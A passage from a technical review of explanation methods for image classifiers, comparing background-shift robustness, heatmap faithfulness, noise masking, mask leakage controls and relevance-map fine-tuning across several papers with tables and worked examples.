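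More balanced comparisons give more modest results. When You grouped cases into narrow bands of total response, the average AUROC was 0.677 for DECAF and 0.517 for the total. In another comparison, simple models were trained to predict the behaviours and tested on a family of networks they had not seen. They reached 0.862 with the DECAF scores and 0.867 with other summaries of the same responses, such as how often the sign changed. The sorting is a readable way to present the responses, but it doesn't seem to extract more from them than simpler statistics do. With scores from six heatmap methods, the models reached only 0.737. Adding these to the DECAF scores raised the result from 0.862 to 0.918, so the heatmaps contained some information that the responses lacked.

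The intermediate stages are more useful when the change being studied differs from the one used to compute the scores. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, Lei You ranked body parts by their evidence and compared the ranking with the effect of removing the parts by a different method from the one used for the scores. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.406 for nine-stage evidence and 0.324 for the final contrast. On ImageNet, where the test used the same removal method as the scores, the two were almost equal at 0.379 and 0.371.

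### The same images, revealed differently

In the audit, the whole picture gradually sharpens and changes. Lei You also tried revealing it patch by patch. Both methods produced the same finished images, but the total response was nearly 80% larger when the picture was revealed patch by patch. Evidence stayed about the same, while contradiction grew about 1.8-fold and fragility more than fourfold.

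The way of revealing the image also changed which classifiers seemed most affected by backgrounds. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the classifier rankings under the two ways.

| Score | Random-class background | Next-class background |
|---|---|---|
| Total response | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Evidence | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Contradiction | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |
| Fragility | 0.69 | 0.71 |

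A ranking by total response is nearly worthless as a description of the classifiers, because another reasonable way of uncovering the same photographs produces an almost unrelated ranking. The final contrast avoids this problem because it uses only the finished images. Deletion tests of heatmaps also average over incomplete images, and the results of the breast-scan experiments described earlier likewise depended on how patches were removed.

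The three scores describe the classifier's responses, not their causes. You writes that the roles "are not claims about hidden causal mechanisms." The scores depend on the chosen pair of images, the output measured, the way of revealing the picture and the 0.02 threshold. A high fragility score may mean that the classifier is near a decision boundary, or only that half-revealed pictures are unusual inputs for it.

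### Replacing the background inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, look inside the network for the point at which the background's influence leaves the background's location. They run a classifier on an image $x$ and on a version $x'$ with another background, and store the internal states of both runs after each layer. For Waterbirds, this means replacing a water background with a land one or the reverse. They then process $x$ again, but at layer $l$ they overwrite the states at the background's positions with those from $x'$:

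$$\tilde h_l = (1-M_l)\odot h_l + M_l\odot h'_l$$

Here $M_l$ is 1 at background positions and 0 elsewhere. The rest of the network runs as usual and produces a new score $\tilde z_l$ for the class originally predicted. Withdrawability is the share of the background effect that this replacement reproduces:

$$W_l = \frac{z(x)-\tilde z_l}{z(x)-z(x')}$$

Suppose the score is 6 on the original background and 2 on the new one. If replacing the background's states at an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, withdrawability is 0.9, and most of the background's influence can still be removed from where it entered. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 5.6, withdrawability is 0.1.

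Locality measures where the internal states of the two runs differ. It is the share of the total difference found at the set of background positions $B$:

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u\in B}\lVert h_l(u)-h'_l(u)\rVert}{\sum_{u}\lVert h_l(u)-h'_l(u)\rVert}$$

A difference between internal states may not affect the answer, so Wang and Lu measure both the difference and its effect. They call it "lock-in" when withdrawability falls to 0.20 or below and stays there for at least three consecutive layers.

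The experiments used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on several datasets. One of these, UrbanCars, contains images of city and country cars, each usually shown with a matching background and a matching object nearby. The UrbanCars results combine the effects of the background and the object. Layer depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last.

| Dataset | Network | Locality falls before lock-in | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
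|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | Transformer | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | Transformer | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |
| ImageNet-9 | ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 83.8% | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-9 | Transformer | 80.3% | 87.1% | 0.63 |

In a typical case, changes at the background's own positions can no longer remove its influence after about three fifths of the network. These percentages cover only pairs in which the new background lowered the score by at least 0.5, which were about half of the usable pairs on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. The table therefore describes images where the background mattered.

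In Wang and Lu's controls, replacing a background with another of the same kind, such as water with water, didn't produce the pattern, and neither did overwriting randomly chosen positions. Overwriting a wider area delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it, so the measured depth depends partly on how much of the network's state the researchers replace.

Lock-in depth also depends on the replacement background. For 2,312 images tested with a second background, the two sets of depths had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 0.11. For about one image in seven, the depths differed by more than a fifth of the network. The measurements are therefore more informative about an average over many images than about the exact layer for one photograph.

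The fall in locality is surprisingly large. Wang and Lu count a fall when locality drops below half its starting value. If a background filled 80% of the picture and the differences were spread evenly over all positions, locality would still be 0.8. For locality to fall that far, the differences usually have to be stronger at the object's positions than at the background's, although only the background has changed. This may be what happens, since a network might concentrate information from the scene at the object's positions, but other researchers should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on it.

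### Correcting the background's influence before lock-in

Wang and Lu turned the analysis into a method called Evidence Reset. A small added network chooses a layer for each image, and another replaces the states at the background's positions with estimates of what they would have been without the cue. The classifier stays unchanged. The method doesn't need a second image at test time, but it needs a mask of the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the two networks.

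| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Reset at the best single layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Choosing the layer separately for each image added 2.4 and 3.4 points over the best single layer. Resets before lock-in also gave worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than later resets. This supports the claim that lock-in marks a real change, but it is not independent evidence. The reset also alters only the cue's positions, so it would be expected to fail once those positions no longer control the prediction.

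On ImageNet-9, the background gap shrank from 14.1 to 7.7 points for the ResNet-50 and from 13.1 to 7.0 for the transformer. Nearly all of the improvement came from higher accuracy on random backgrounds. Before the reset, the ResNet-50 scored only 76.2% on the original images, about 20 points below the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, so its gap isn't directly comparable with theirs.

The mask has to be accurate. In one experiment on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 85.4% with a perfect mask to 70.7% with a mask that missed large pieces of the background. The paper doesn't explain why even the 85.4% is well below the 93.8% in its main comparison.

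Wang and Lu used an existing technique to erase the cue from the network's states until a linear test could identify it only 50.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions moved towards those for the image without the cue, but 28% of the original distance remained. A concept-based explanation that relies on a linear test, such as TCAV, might therefore fail to detect "water" in a late layer even though the network's answer still depends on the water.

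### What a late-layer heatmap may hide

Grad-CAM takes its heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this by arguing that late layers capture high-level content and "retain spatial information". Maps from earlier layers located the object less well in their tests, but these tests did not measure whether the maps were faithful to the classifier.

A cell in a late layer draws on an area of the photograph, called its receptive field, that is much larger than the patch beneath the cell. *HM* (2022), a paper on outlining objects from a few examples, points out that a single cell can contain information about both an elephant and its surroundings. If Wang and Lu's results hold, much of the background's influence may have moved into the object's cells by the time Grad-CAM makes its map.

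For a ResNet-50, this can be worked out exactly. The network averages the cells of its last layer and computes the class score as a weighted sum, so the score is a constant plus one contribution $g(u)$ from each cell $u$. In this design, $g(u)$ is also the Grad-CAM heat at that cell, before Grad-CAM drops negative values. With $g'(u)$ for the image with the other background, withdrawability at the last layer is

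$$W = \frac{\sum_{u\in B}\big(g(u)-g'(u)\big)}{\sum_{u}\big(g(u)-g'(u)\big)}$$

If lock-in lasts to this layer and $W$ is at most 0.20, then at least 80% of the background effect comes from the object's cells. Suppose, with invented numbers and a constant of zero, that a cow on pasture scores 6, with 5 from the cow's cells and 1 from the background's. On a beach, the cow's cells contribute 2.2 and the background's 0.8, for a score of 3. The pasture map puts five sixths of its heat on the cow, even though replacing the pasture with a beach halves the score. The map correctly shows which cells raised the score, but someone who reads it as a map of the photograph will wrongly conclude that the pasture hardly mattered.

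This is an inference from the measurements, because Wang and Lu don't compute heatmaps. They mention an opposite error, in which a map still highlights a cue's location after that location no longer affects the answer, but they don't test for it. A direct test would compute Grad-CAM for both images in a pair and check whether the heat on the object changes when only the background does.

The argument is weaker for transformers. The one Wang and Lu tested has a class token, an extra state that gathers information from the whole image for the final answer. They never count this token as part of the background, so lock-in may mean that the influence has moved into the class token rather than into the object's positions. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026), the nearest experiment on transformers, found that the representation of one part of an object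 contains a good deal of information about its other parts. It concludes that attention-based explanations can't be faithful when representations are mixed in this way, but it studied leakage within objects, not from the background.

However, in Yang and Kim's collages, Grad-CAM's heat on a dog closely followed the dog's measured effect on the scene network, which would be unlikely if late layers always scrambled locations. How much the locations get mixed may depend on the network and the size of the object. Methods that change the photograph and measure the effect on the output, such as occlusion and LIME, avoid this problem because they don't depend on a late cell representing the pixels beneath it.

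Some classifiers rely on the same assumption to remove the background. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes late masking, which sets the background's cells in the last layer to zero before the network averages them. Any background information already in the object's cells survives the mask. For this reason, Aniraj and colleagues hide the background in the photograph itself, before it reaches the classifier.

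## A mask applied before classification, tested on both kinds of shift

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, also hide part of the photograph before classifying it, and they use the mask as the explanation. They claim that the mask shows evidence sufficient for the prediction, and they tested their system on background swaps and ImageNet-A. Accuracy on these test sets can't confirm the claim, because the classifier may receive information about the background that a person looking at the mask would miss.

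### Noise in place of the hidden pixels

The system has two networks. The mask generator is a UNet, which shrinks an image to capture its overall content and then enlarges the result to recover detail. It takes the whole photograph and gives every pixel a value between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep). The classifier is a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

Painting the hidden pixels black would create pictures very unlike ordinary photographs. Formby and colleagues instead fill them with noise that matches the photograph's average and spread. With $x$ for the photograph, $M$ for the mask and $G$ for standard Gaussian noise, the masked image is

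$$x_{\text{masked}} = M\odot x + (1-M)\odot N, \qquad N = G\cdot\text{SD}(x) + \text{mean}(x)$$

A pixel with a mask value of 1 stays as it is, and one with a value of 0 becomes pure noise. A value of 0.3 gives a mix of 30% original pixel and 70% noise.

The same classifier labels both the masked image and the original. The mask generator and the classifier train together on the sum of five equally weighted losses.

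| Loss | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Masked classification | Wrong labels for the masked image |
| Unmasked classification | Wrong labels for the original image |
| Sparsity | A mix of mask values that differs from a target mix, in which most values are near 0 or 1 |
| Smoothness | Large differences between neighbouring mask values |
| Consistency | Differences between the classifier's internal representations of the two images |

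The target for the sparsity loss is a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5, which has a mean of about 0.29. Formby and colleagues fit a beta distribution to each mask's values and penalize its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Without this loss, training doesn't push the generator to hide anything. When they removed it on CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small photographs, the masks turned almost uniformly white.

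However, the sparsity loss depends only on how many pixels have each value, not where they are. In ultrasound scans, the black border largely satisfied the loss, and the masks often kept the central part of the scan. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the average mask value was about 0.5, well above the target's 0.29. The masks therefore keep roughly half of a typical picture, which can include a lot of background.

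### A gain on swaps but not on ImageNet-A

For the swap test, Formby and colleagues cut out objects using ImageNet-S, a dataset of pixel-level outlines for objects in part of ImageNet. They pasted each object onto a scene chosen at random from ten: forest, jungle, lake, underwater, mountain range, tundra, desert, beach, sky and city. The baseline is a ResNet-18 trained without masks.

| Prediction | ImageNet | Swapped backgrounds | ImageNet-A |
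|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.22% | 57.23% | 1.98% |
| Unmasked | 69.76% | 57.31% | 1.87% |
| Masked | 68.02% | 59.97% | 2.09% |

On swapped backgrounds, the masked predictions beat the baseline by 2.74 points. The paper doesn't give the number of swapped images, but a gain of this size would exceed two standard errors with about 2,600 images or more. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so it is harder to judge whether the gain would persist after retraining.

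The baseline is 12.99 points less accurate on the swaps than on ordinary ImageNet, and the masked predictions are 8.05 points less accurate. Of the 4.94-point difference between these losses, 2.74 points come from the masked predictions being better on the swaps and 2.20 from their being worse on ordinary photographs, so the difference overstates how much the masks help on the swaps. The swaps also include only objects with outlines in ImageNet-S. If those photographs are easier than average, both losses underestimate the effect of changing the background. Measuring accuracy on the same photographs before the swap would have avoided this problem.

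There is also no same-class control like ImageNet-9's Mixed-Same, so some of the gain could come from the classifier handling pasted images better in general. It trained on images in which a recognizable region borders unrelated noise, so an object's abrupt edge may affect it less.

The unmasked predictions gained only 0.08 points on the swaps. They come from the same classifier as the masked ones, so training with masks did not by itself make it robust, and the improvement depends on hiding pixels at test time. Formby and colleagues offer the unmasked prediction as a way to avoid the mask's loss of accuracy, but a user who chooses it also gives up the gain on swapped backgrounds. Their three printed examples look more favorable because both the masked and the unmasked predictions were correct in each, including one of a jay on a beach that the baseline classified as a sea lion.

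On ImageNet-A, the masked predictions gained 0.11 points. ResNets start near zero there because a ResNet-50 filtered the photographs. Of the 7,500 images, the baseline labelled about 149 correctly and the masked predictions about 157, a difference of 8. If the two sets of errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

$$\sqrt{7500\,(0.0198\times0.9802 + 0.0209\times0.9791)} \approx 17 \text{ images}$$

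The gain is therefore less than half a standard error. Testing both classifiers on the same photographs can make the comparison more precise, but not by enough to matter here. A gain of 8 images would be at least two standard errors only if there were no more than 16 photographs that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. That is very unlikely for two separately trained networks that each get about 150 right.

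When Li and colleagues cropped the surroundings out of ImageNet-A photographs without enlarging the objects, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 16.9%. A mask that hid the surroundings equally well should have gained more than a tenth of a point, even with a smaller network. Perhaps the masks keep misleading objects in cluttered scenes or miss small foxes and stingrays. Pasted objects may be easier for the generator to mask because their edges and lighting don't match the scene. Formby and colleagues don't report how much of each mask falls on the object, although they could have measured this for the swaps with the ImageNet-S outlines.

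### Information that gets past the mask

The claim of sufficiency is true in one sense, because the masked prediction uses only the masked image. But sufficiency is a weak property, since the whole photograph is sufficient too. If a mask keeps a cow and the grass around its feet, it doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the cow or the grass. Formby and colleagues also say that the mask is not a complete account of what the classifier used.

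A more serious objection is that the shape of the mask can carry information about the background. The generator processes the whole photograph, including the parts it then hides. It could draw a slightly wider outline on grass than on sand, and a classifier trained alongside it could learn to infer the background from the width of the outline.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed an extreme case with L2X, an earlier method that also trains a selector and a classifier together. When the selector kept only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the classifier still got 96.0% right. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or a 7, so the selector had in effect recognized the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

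The paper also proves that such codes can be the best solution to the training problem. The optimal selector keeps at most one pixel if the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and every pixel kept adds to the loss. This proof doesn't carry over directly to Formby and colleagues' system, whose sparsity loss pushes the mask toward a particular mix of values instead of the fewest pixels. The smoothness loss also penalizes isolated dots, and the printed masks mostly follow visible structures. A code for the whole label therefore seems unlikely, but a subtler signal about the background would be hard to spot by eye.

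The consistency loss may even encourage such a signal, because it pushes the masked image's representation towards the original's, including anything the classifier takes from the background. If grass affects the original's representation, the generator can lower the loss by keeping some grass or by encoding its presence in the mask's shape.

The noise can also carry information about the hidden background, because its mean and spread are calculated from the whole photograph, including the hidden pixels. ImageNet pictures enter the network at 224 by 224 pixels, so hiding half of one leaves about 25,000 noise values. Their average differs from the photograph's true mean by only about 1/158 of the standard deviation. If the mean is calculated separately for each colour channel, which the paper doesn't specify, the noise covering a pasture will have a green tint. Using the same mean and spread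 for every photograph would remove this information. Pixels with intermediate mask values also let a faint copy of the scene through.

### When a selection gives something away

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give this problem a precise definition. Let $x_v$ be the pixel values in the visible region $v$, and $y$ the label. An explanation is "encoding" if knowing that the selector chose $v$ changes the probability of the label beyond what the visible values imply:

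$$P(y \mid x_v,\ v \text{ selected}) \neq P(y \mid x_v)$$

One of their examples uses three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. When $c$ is heads, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time, and when $c$ is tails, it matches $b$ 90% of the time. A selector uses $c$ to reveal only the coin that the label usually matches. Someone who saw $a$ without knowing why it was revealed could predict the label correctly 70% of the time (90% when $c$ is heads, 50% when it is tails). Someone who knew how the selector works would be right 90% of the time, because seeing $a$ would tell them that $c$ was heads. The extra 20 points come from $c$, which the explanation never shows. In a photograph, the background could have the same role as $c$.

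Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, prove that a feature selection avoids leakage only if its probability doesn't depend on the hidden values or the label. Their method meets this condition by revealing features in steps and basing each choice only on the features already revealed. A generator that processes the whole photograph doesn't generally meet it.

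The condition is very strict for photographs, though. Even a perfect outline of a cow violates it, because the outline implies that the hidden pixels don't show that cow. This leak is harmless if the outline is the same on pasture and on a beach. For a background swap, a leak matters only if the mask carries information about the scene and the classifier uses it.

The design guarantees that where the mask is exactly zero, a hidden pixel can affect the masked prediction only through the mask itself and through the mean and spread of the noise. Grad-CAM, which works with late-layer cells, doesn't guarantee this.

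The guarantee doesn't cover the prediction on the unmasked image. Formby and colleagues treat agreement between the two predictions as strong evidence that the visible region is sufficient for the decision, but the classifier could use the grass to label the original image and the cow to label the masked one. Training pushes both predictions towards the same label anyway.

They also tested the masks on predictions made without masking, by inserting the photograph's pixels into a noise image, or deleting them from the photograph, in order of mask value. The predicted class's probability averaged 57.5% during insertion, where higher is better, and 16.0% during deletion, where lower is better. Occlusion maps scored 57.2% and 18.7%. The comparison is biased towards the masks because the classifier had trained on pictures with noise in the same places where these masks put it.

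### Controls that would answer the objection

Jethani and colleagues propose a control called EVAL-X. They train a separate classifier on images with random pixels hidden, so that it cannot learn the selector's code, and then give it the pixels the selector chose. REAL-X, their own method, trains its classifier in the same way from the start.

| Method | Task | Its own classifier | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
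| L2X | Ten digits | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| REAL-X | Ten digits | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | Chest X-rays, two classes | 75.0% | 54.0% |

On the digits, L2X falls to about chance accuracy. The X-ray experiment is closer to Formby and colleagues' system, because its selector was also a UNet and chose among square patches instead of single pixels. This control could be adapted to their system by training a ResNet-18 on photographs covered by smooth, random patches of noise. If that network classified images with the generator's masks nearly as accurately as the original classifier does, the visible pixels would be enough to explain the accuracy.

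The control is imperfect. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but that when explanations must be small, an encoding explanation can outscore a non-encoding one. In the coin example, revealing $a$ or $b$ scores higher than always revealing $c$, which predicts nothing on its own. They therefore developed another score, STRIPE-X, that ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

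Another control uses the mask without the photograph. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, turned heatmaps of small photographs into black-and-white masks and trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. The network identified the correct class out of ten almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. A high score on Formby and colleagues' masks would be ambiguous, because the outline of a cow is legitimate evidence of a cow. Their swap set allows a more specific test, in which a network has to identify the scene from the mask alone. The ten scenes were assigned at random, so if the masks carry no information about the background, the network should be right about 10% of the time.

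A third option is to exchange masks between two images. Let $x$ and $x'$ show the same object on different backgrounds, with masks $M$ and $M'$, and let $q$ be the probability of the true class. The effect of the swap then splits into two parts:

$$q(x,M)-q(x',M') = \big[q(x,M)-q(x',M)\big] + \big[q(x',M)-q(x',M')\big]$$

In the first bracket, the mask stays the same and the background changes, so any difference comes from the noise or from background pixels that the mask lets through. In the second, only the mask changes. Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the first image, 0.85 for the second image under the first image's mask, and 0.60 for the second image under its own mask. The visible background and the noise then account for 0.05 of the 0.30 drop, and the new mask accounts for 0.25. Some or all of that 0.25 may arise because the new mask covers more of the object, so 0.25 is an upper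 limit on the effect of background information in the mask's shape.

Formby and colleagues have the swapped images and trained networks that these tests require, but they report none of the tests. Their claim that the visible pixels are sufficient could still be largely right.

### What a better selector changes

Aniraj and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the selector's training matters. In iFAM, the selector also processes the whole image, but it passes only the chosen patches to a second network, without adding noise or partly hiding any of them. The positions of those patches can still carry information from outside the mask, so the paper's statement that the second network cannot use anything outside it is slightly too strong.

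The full system, with four object parts, classified 86.1% of birds correctly on unfamiliar backgrounds. Aniraj and colleagues then removed the losses that shape the selected regions into consistent parts and reduced the number of parts to one. This left a selector and classifier trained together in the way that Jethani and colleagues criticize, and accuracy fell to 80.2%. Using soft masks instead of binary ones lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The selector may have caused the 5.9-point drop by encoding the class in the mask or by simply selecting background, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

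In another of their experiments, a mask did expose a background cue. They trained iFAM to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which cats were mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and let the selector use eight parts. One part consistently covered indoor objects instead of animals. When they excluded it, accuracy on the worst group rose from 78.8% to 81.7%. A user could have found the cue by looking at a few masks, and removing the part confirmed that it affected the output.

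### Masks over features instead of pixels

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, place the masks inside a convolutional network. At the last two or three stages, a small added network selects which cells to keep. AIM sets the other cells to zero, combines what remains from the different stages and computes the label from the result. It trains on image labels alone. For the bird datasets, an additional loss gradually reduces the share of cells kept to 25% or 35%.

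Alshami and colleagues report both accuracy and localization, which is the share of Grad-CAM heat that falls inside the bird's outline. They tested on the usual Waterbirds, on a version in which all the training birds have matching backgrounds, and on TravelingBirds, where each of 200 species has its own kind of scene in training but not in testing. The table gives accuracy first and localization second, both in percent. Accuracy is for the worst group on Waterbirds and for all images on TravelingBirds.

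| ConvNeXt-tiny network | Waterbirds, 95% matching | Waterbirds, 100% matching | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIM | 81.6 / 68.3 | 39.6 / 57.2 | 59.5 / 74.4 |
| Two stages, 25% kept | 92.7 / 75.0 | 74.0 / 58.0 | 77.4 / 85.0 |
| Two stages, 35% kept | 92.3 / 71.7 | 78.1 / 68.5 | 71.0 / 77.7 |
| Three stages, 25% kept | 91.2 / 77.1 | 73.6 / 60.1 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| Three stages, 35% kept | 90.7 / 63.0 | 77.1 / 57.2 | 71.5 / 72.6 |

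These gains are far larger than the 2.74 points from noise masking, but the bird datasets are a very different test. They have a strong background cue built into their training images, so a mask has much more to correct. The most striking result is on Waterbirds with 100% matching backgrounds, where no training image contradicts the rule that water means waterbird. Training on these labels doesn't favor the bird over the background, so the improvement must come from how AIM restricts and combines the cells.

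This improvement depends heavily on the network. With 100% matching backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose by up to 38.5 points for ConvNeXt-tiny. For a ResNet-50, it rose from 41.3% to 52.2% with the better of two settings, but the standard deviation between runs was 9.1 points. For a ResNet-101, it rose only from 36.5% to 38.8%.

Alshami and colleagues say that what the viewer sees in the mask causes the output. That claim is less secure than it would be for a mask applied to the photograph, because AIM has the same weakness as late masking. The small network that chooses the cells also uses an average over the whole feature grid, so the background can influence the mask's shape.

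An experiment in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* gives an idea of how much information can remain in the kept cells. It used the same bird outlines, drawn by a segmentation network, to mask either the photograph or the cells of a larger ConvNeXt. The classifiers were trained on ordinary bird photographs and tested on birds with swapped backgrounds.

| Where the mask is applied | Accuracy on swapped backgrounds |
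|---|---|
| No mask | 76.2% |
| Cells after the last stage | 78.4% |
| Cells one stage earlier | 80.0% |
| Photograph | 87.0% |

Masking the photograph helped about five times as much as masking the last stage with the same outlines. AIM learns its masks together with the features, so less of the background may reach the cells it keeps, but this can't be determined from a localization score. Setting cells to zero also tends to remove Grad-CAM heat from them, so a better Grad-CAM score can be partly a direct result of the masking.

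Accuracy and localization don't always improve together. With three stages and 35% of the cells kept, AIM raised worst-group accuracy on the usual Waterbirds by 9.1 points, while localization fell by 5.3. On the version with 100% matching backgrounds, accuracy rose by 37.5 points and localization didn't change. Someone comparing only the heatmap scores would have judged this setting no better than the ordinary network, or worse.

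Participants in a user study preferred the heatmaps of networks with AIM to those of ordinary networks 70.7% of the time, which is weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

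## Fine-tuning a classifier so that its relevance map falls on the object

Masks restrict which parts of a photograph a classifier can use. Another approach leaves the photograph whole and trains the classifier until its heatmap falls on the object. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) applies this approach to vision transformers already trained on ImageNet.

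Their relevance map comes from the network's attention weights $A$, which set how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. In each layer, they multiply these weights by the gradient of the class score, keep the positive results and average them over the layer's parallel attention heads. They then add up the layers' effects in a running table $R$:

$$\bar A = \text{mean}\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

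The row of $R$ that belongs to the class token is the map.

### Three losses and 1,500 photographs

Let $m$ be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and let MSE be the mean squared error. One loss pushes the map towards 0 on the background, and another pushes it towards 1 on the object:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{bg}} = \text{MSE}\big(R\odot(1-m),\,0\big), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{fg}} = \text{MSE}\big(R\odot m,\,1\big)$$

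The confidence loss raises the probability of whichever class $\hat c$ the network already prefers, $\mathcal L_{\text{conf}} = -\log P_{\hat c}$. It keeps the network's answers from drifting while the map changes, and it doesn't need the correct label. The total is

$$\mathcal L = 0.8\,(2\,\mathcal L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,\mathcal L_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{conf}}$$

The foreground loss has a small weight because it encourages equal relevance everywhere on the object, and a network should be able to rely mainly on one part, such as a bird's beak.

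Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned seven transformers on three photographs from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The masks came either from the human-drawn outlines in ImageNet-S or from TokenCut, a method that finds objects using a network trained without labels. They used the same loss weights for all seven models and adjusted only the learning rate.

With human masks, average accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, 5.0 on ObjectNet, 2.7 on ImageNet-R (art, sculptures and other renditions) and 0.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. It fell by 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet. Automatic masks worked just as well, with an average gain of 6.1 points on ImageNet-A and a loss of 0.5 on ImageNet.

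ObjectNet has controlled backgrounds, camera viewpoints and object poses, so a gain on this dataset can come from handling unusual angles better as well as from relying less on the background.

The table gives the results for ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer. ImageNet-v2 is a newer test set collected to resemble the original.

| ViT-B | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
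|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5% | 71.1% | 16.0% | 35.1% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| GradMask | 81.8% | 71.4% | 17.5% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 81.9% | 71.4% | 18.9% | 38.1% | 34.8% | 35.8% |
| Chefer and colleagues, human masks | 80.3% | 70.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| Chefer and colleagues, automatic masks | 80.4% | 69.8% | 23.0% | 40.8% | 35.4% | 35.8% |

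These scores are from 2022 models. The best of the seven reached about 42% on ImageNet-A after fine-tuning, less than half the score of today's largest PE core model without this fine-tuning. The experiment is still useful as evidence about relevance maps.

The improvement extended to classes that were not used in fine-tuning. ViT-B gained 8.1 points on ImageNet-A both for the 500 classes used in fine-tuning and for the others. On ordinary ImageNet, its accuracy stayed at 82.0% for the fine-tuned classes but fell from 81.0% to 78.6% for the rest. Some classes also lost accuracy on the shifted data, such as "pool table" on ImageNet-A, where the photographs tend to show something else in front of the table.

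### GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons

These two older methods, from 2019 and 2017, also penalize heat on the background, but their map is the gradient with respect to the pixels $x$. GradMask uses the score $S_c$ of the correct class, and Right for the Right Reasons uses the log-probabilities of all classes:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GradMask}} = \Big\lVert \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\Big\rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{RRR}} = \Big(\frac{\partial \sum_k \log P_k}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\Big)^2$$

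Both add ordinary training on the correct labels, and neither asks for heat on the object.

The comparison is not quite fair to the other methods. Their inventors applied them throughout training, whereas Chefer and colleagues used them for a short fine-tuning because training large transformers from scratch was too expensive. Chefer and colleagues also had trouble finding settings that worked for these methods, had to tune each model separately, and left out the two largest models.

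The choice of relevance map explains only part of the lead over older methods. When Chefer and colleagues replaced their confidence loss with training on the correct labels, which the older methods use, ViT-B scored 21.5% on ImageNet-A. This was 2.6 points above Right for the Right Reasons, half the original lead, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet no longer fell.

### What the gain proves

Fine-tuning made the maps match the objects' outlines much better because it trained them to do so. The maps therefore can no longer serve as independent evidence that the classifier is right. Accuracy on shifted data is still independent evidence, because fine-tuning used no photographs from ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. The accuracy gains also exceeded the variation between runs with different sets of 500 classes, so the networks did improve.

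It's less certain that the models improved by ignoring backgrounds. The smaller gains on art and sketches fit that account, since such pictures often have plain backgrounds or none. But ViT-B gained 4.6 points on ObjectNet without the background loss and 7.1 with it. DeiT-B, a transformer of the same size trained with a different recipe, gained 1.6 and 4.5. The foreground loss may indirectly reduce reliance on the background, or fine-tuning may help for some other reason. A run with only the confidence loss would have helped separate these explanations, but the ablations don't include one. Chefer and colleagues also didn't measure a background gap, which would have been the most direct test.

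Larger improvements in the relevance map also didn't always come with larger gains in accuracy. The overlap between map and object rose by 17.4 points in a large transformer trained with the AugReg recipe and by 7.5 points in ViT-B, but ViT-B gained more accuracy on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had already reported such a mismatch in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They compared methods that use masks during training to steer a network towards the features an expert had marked as important. Four of the five researchers had introduced one such method, GradMask, earlier that year. The methods improved accuracy under a distribution shift, by an amount that depended on how severe the shift was, but there was "no strong correspondence" between how far a method corrected the maps and how well the network generalized.

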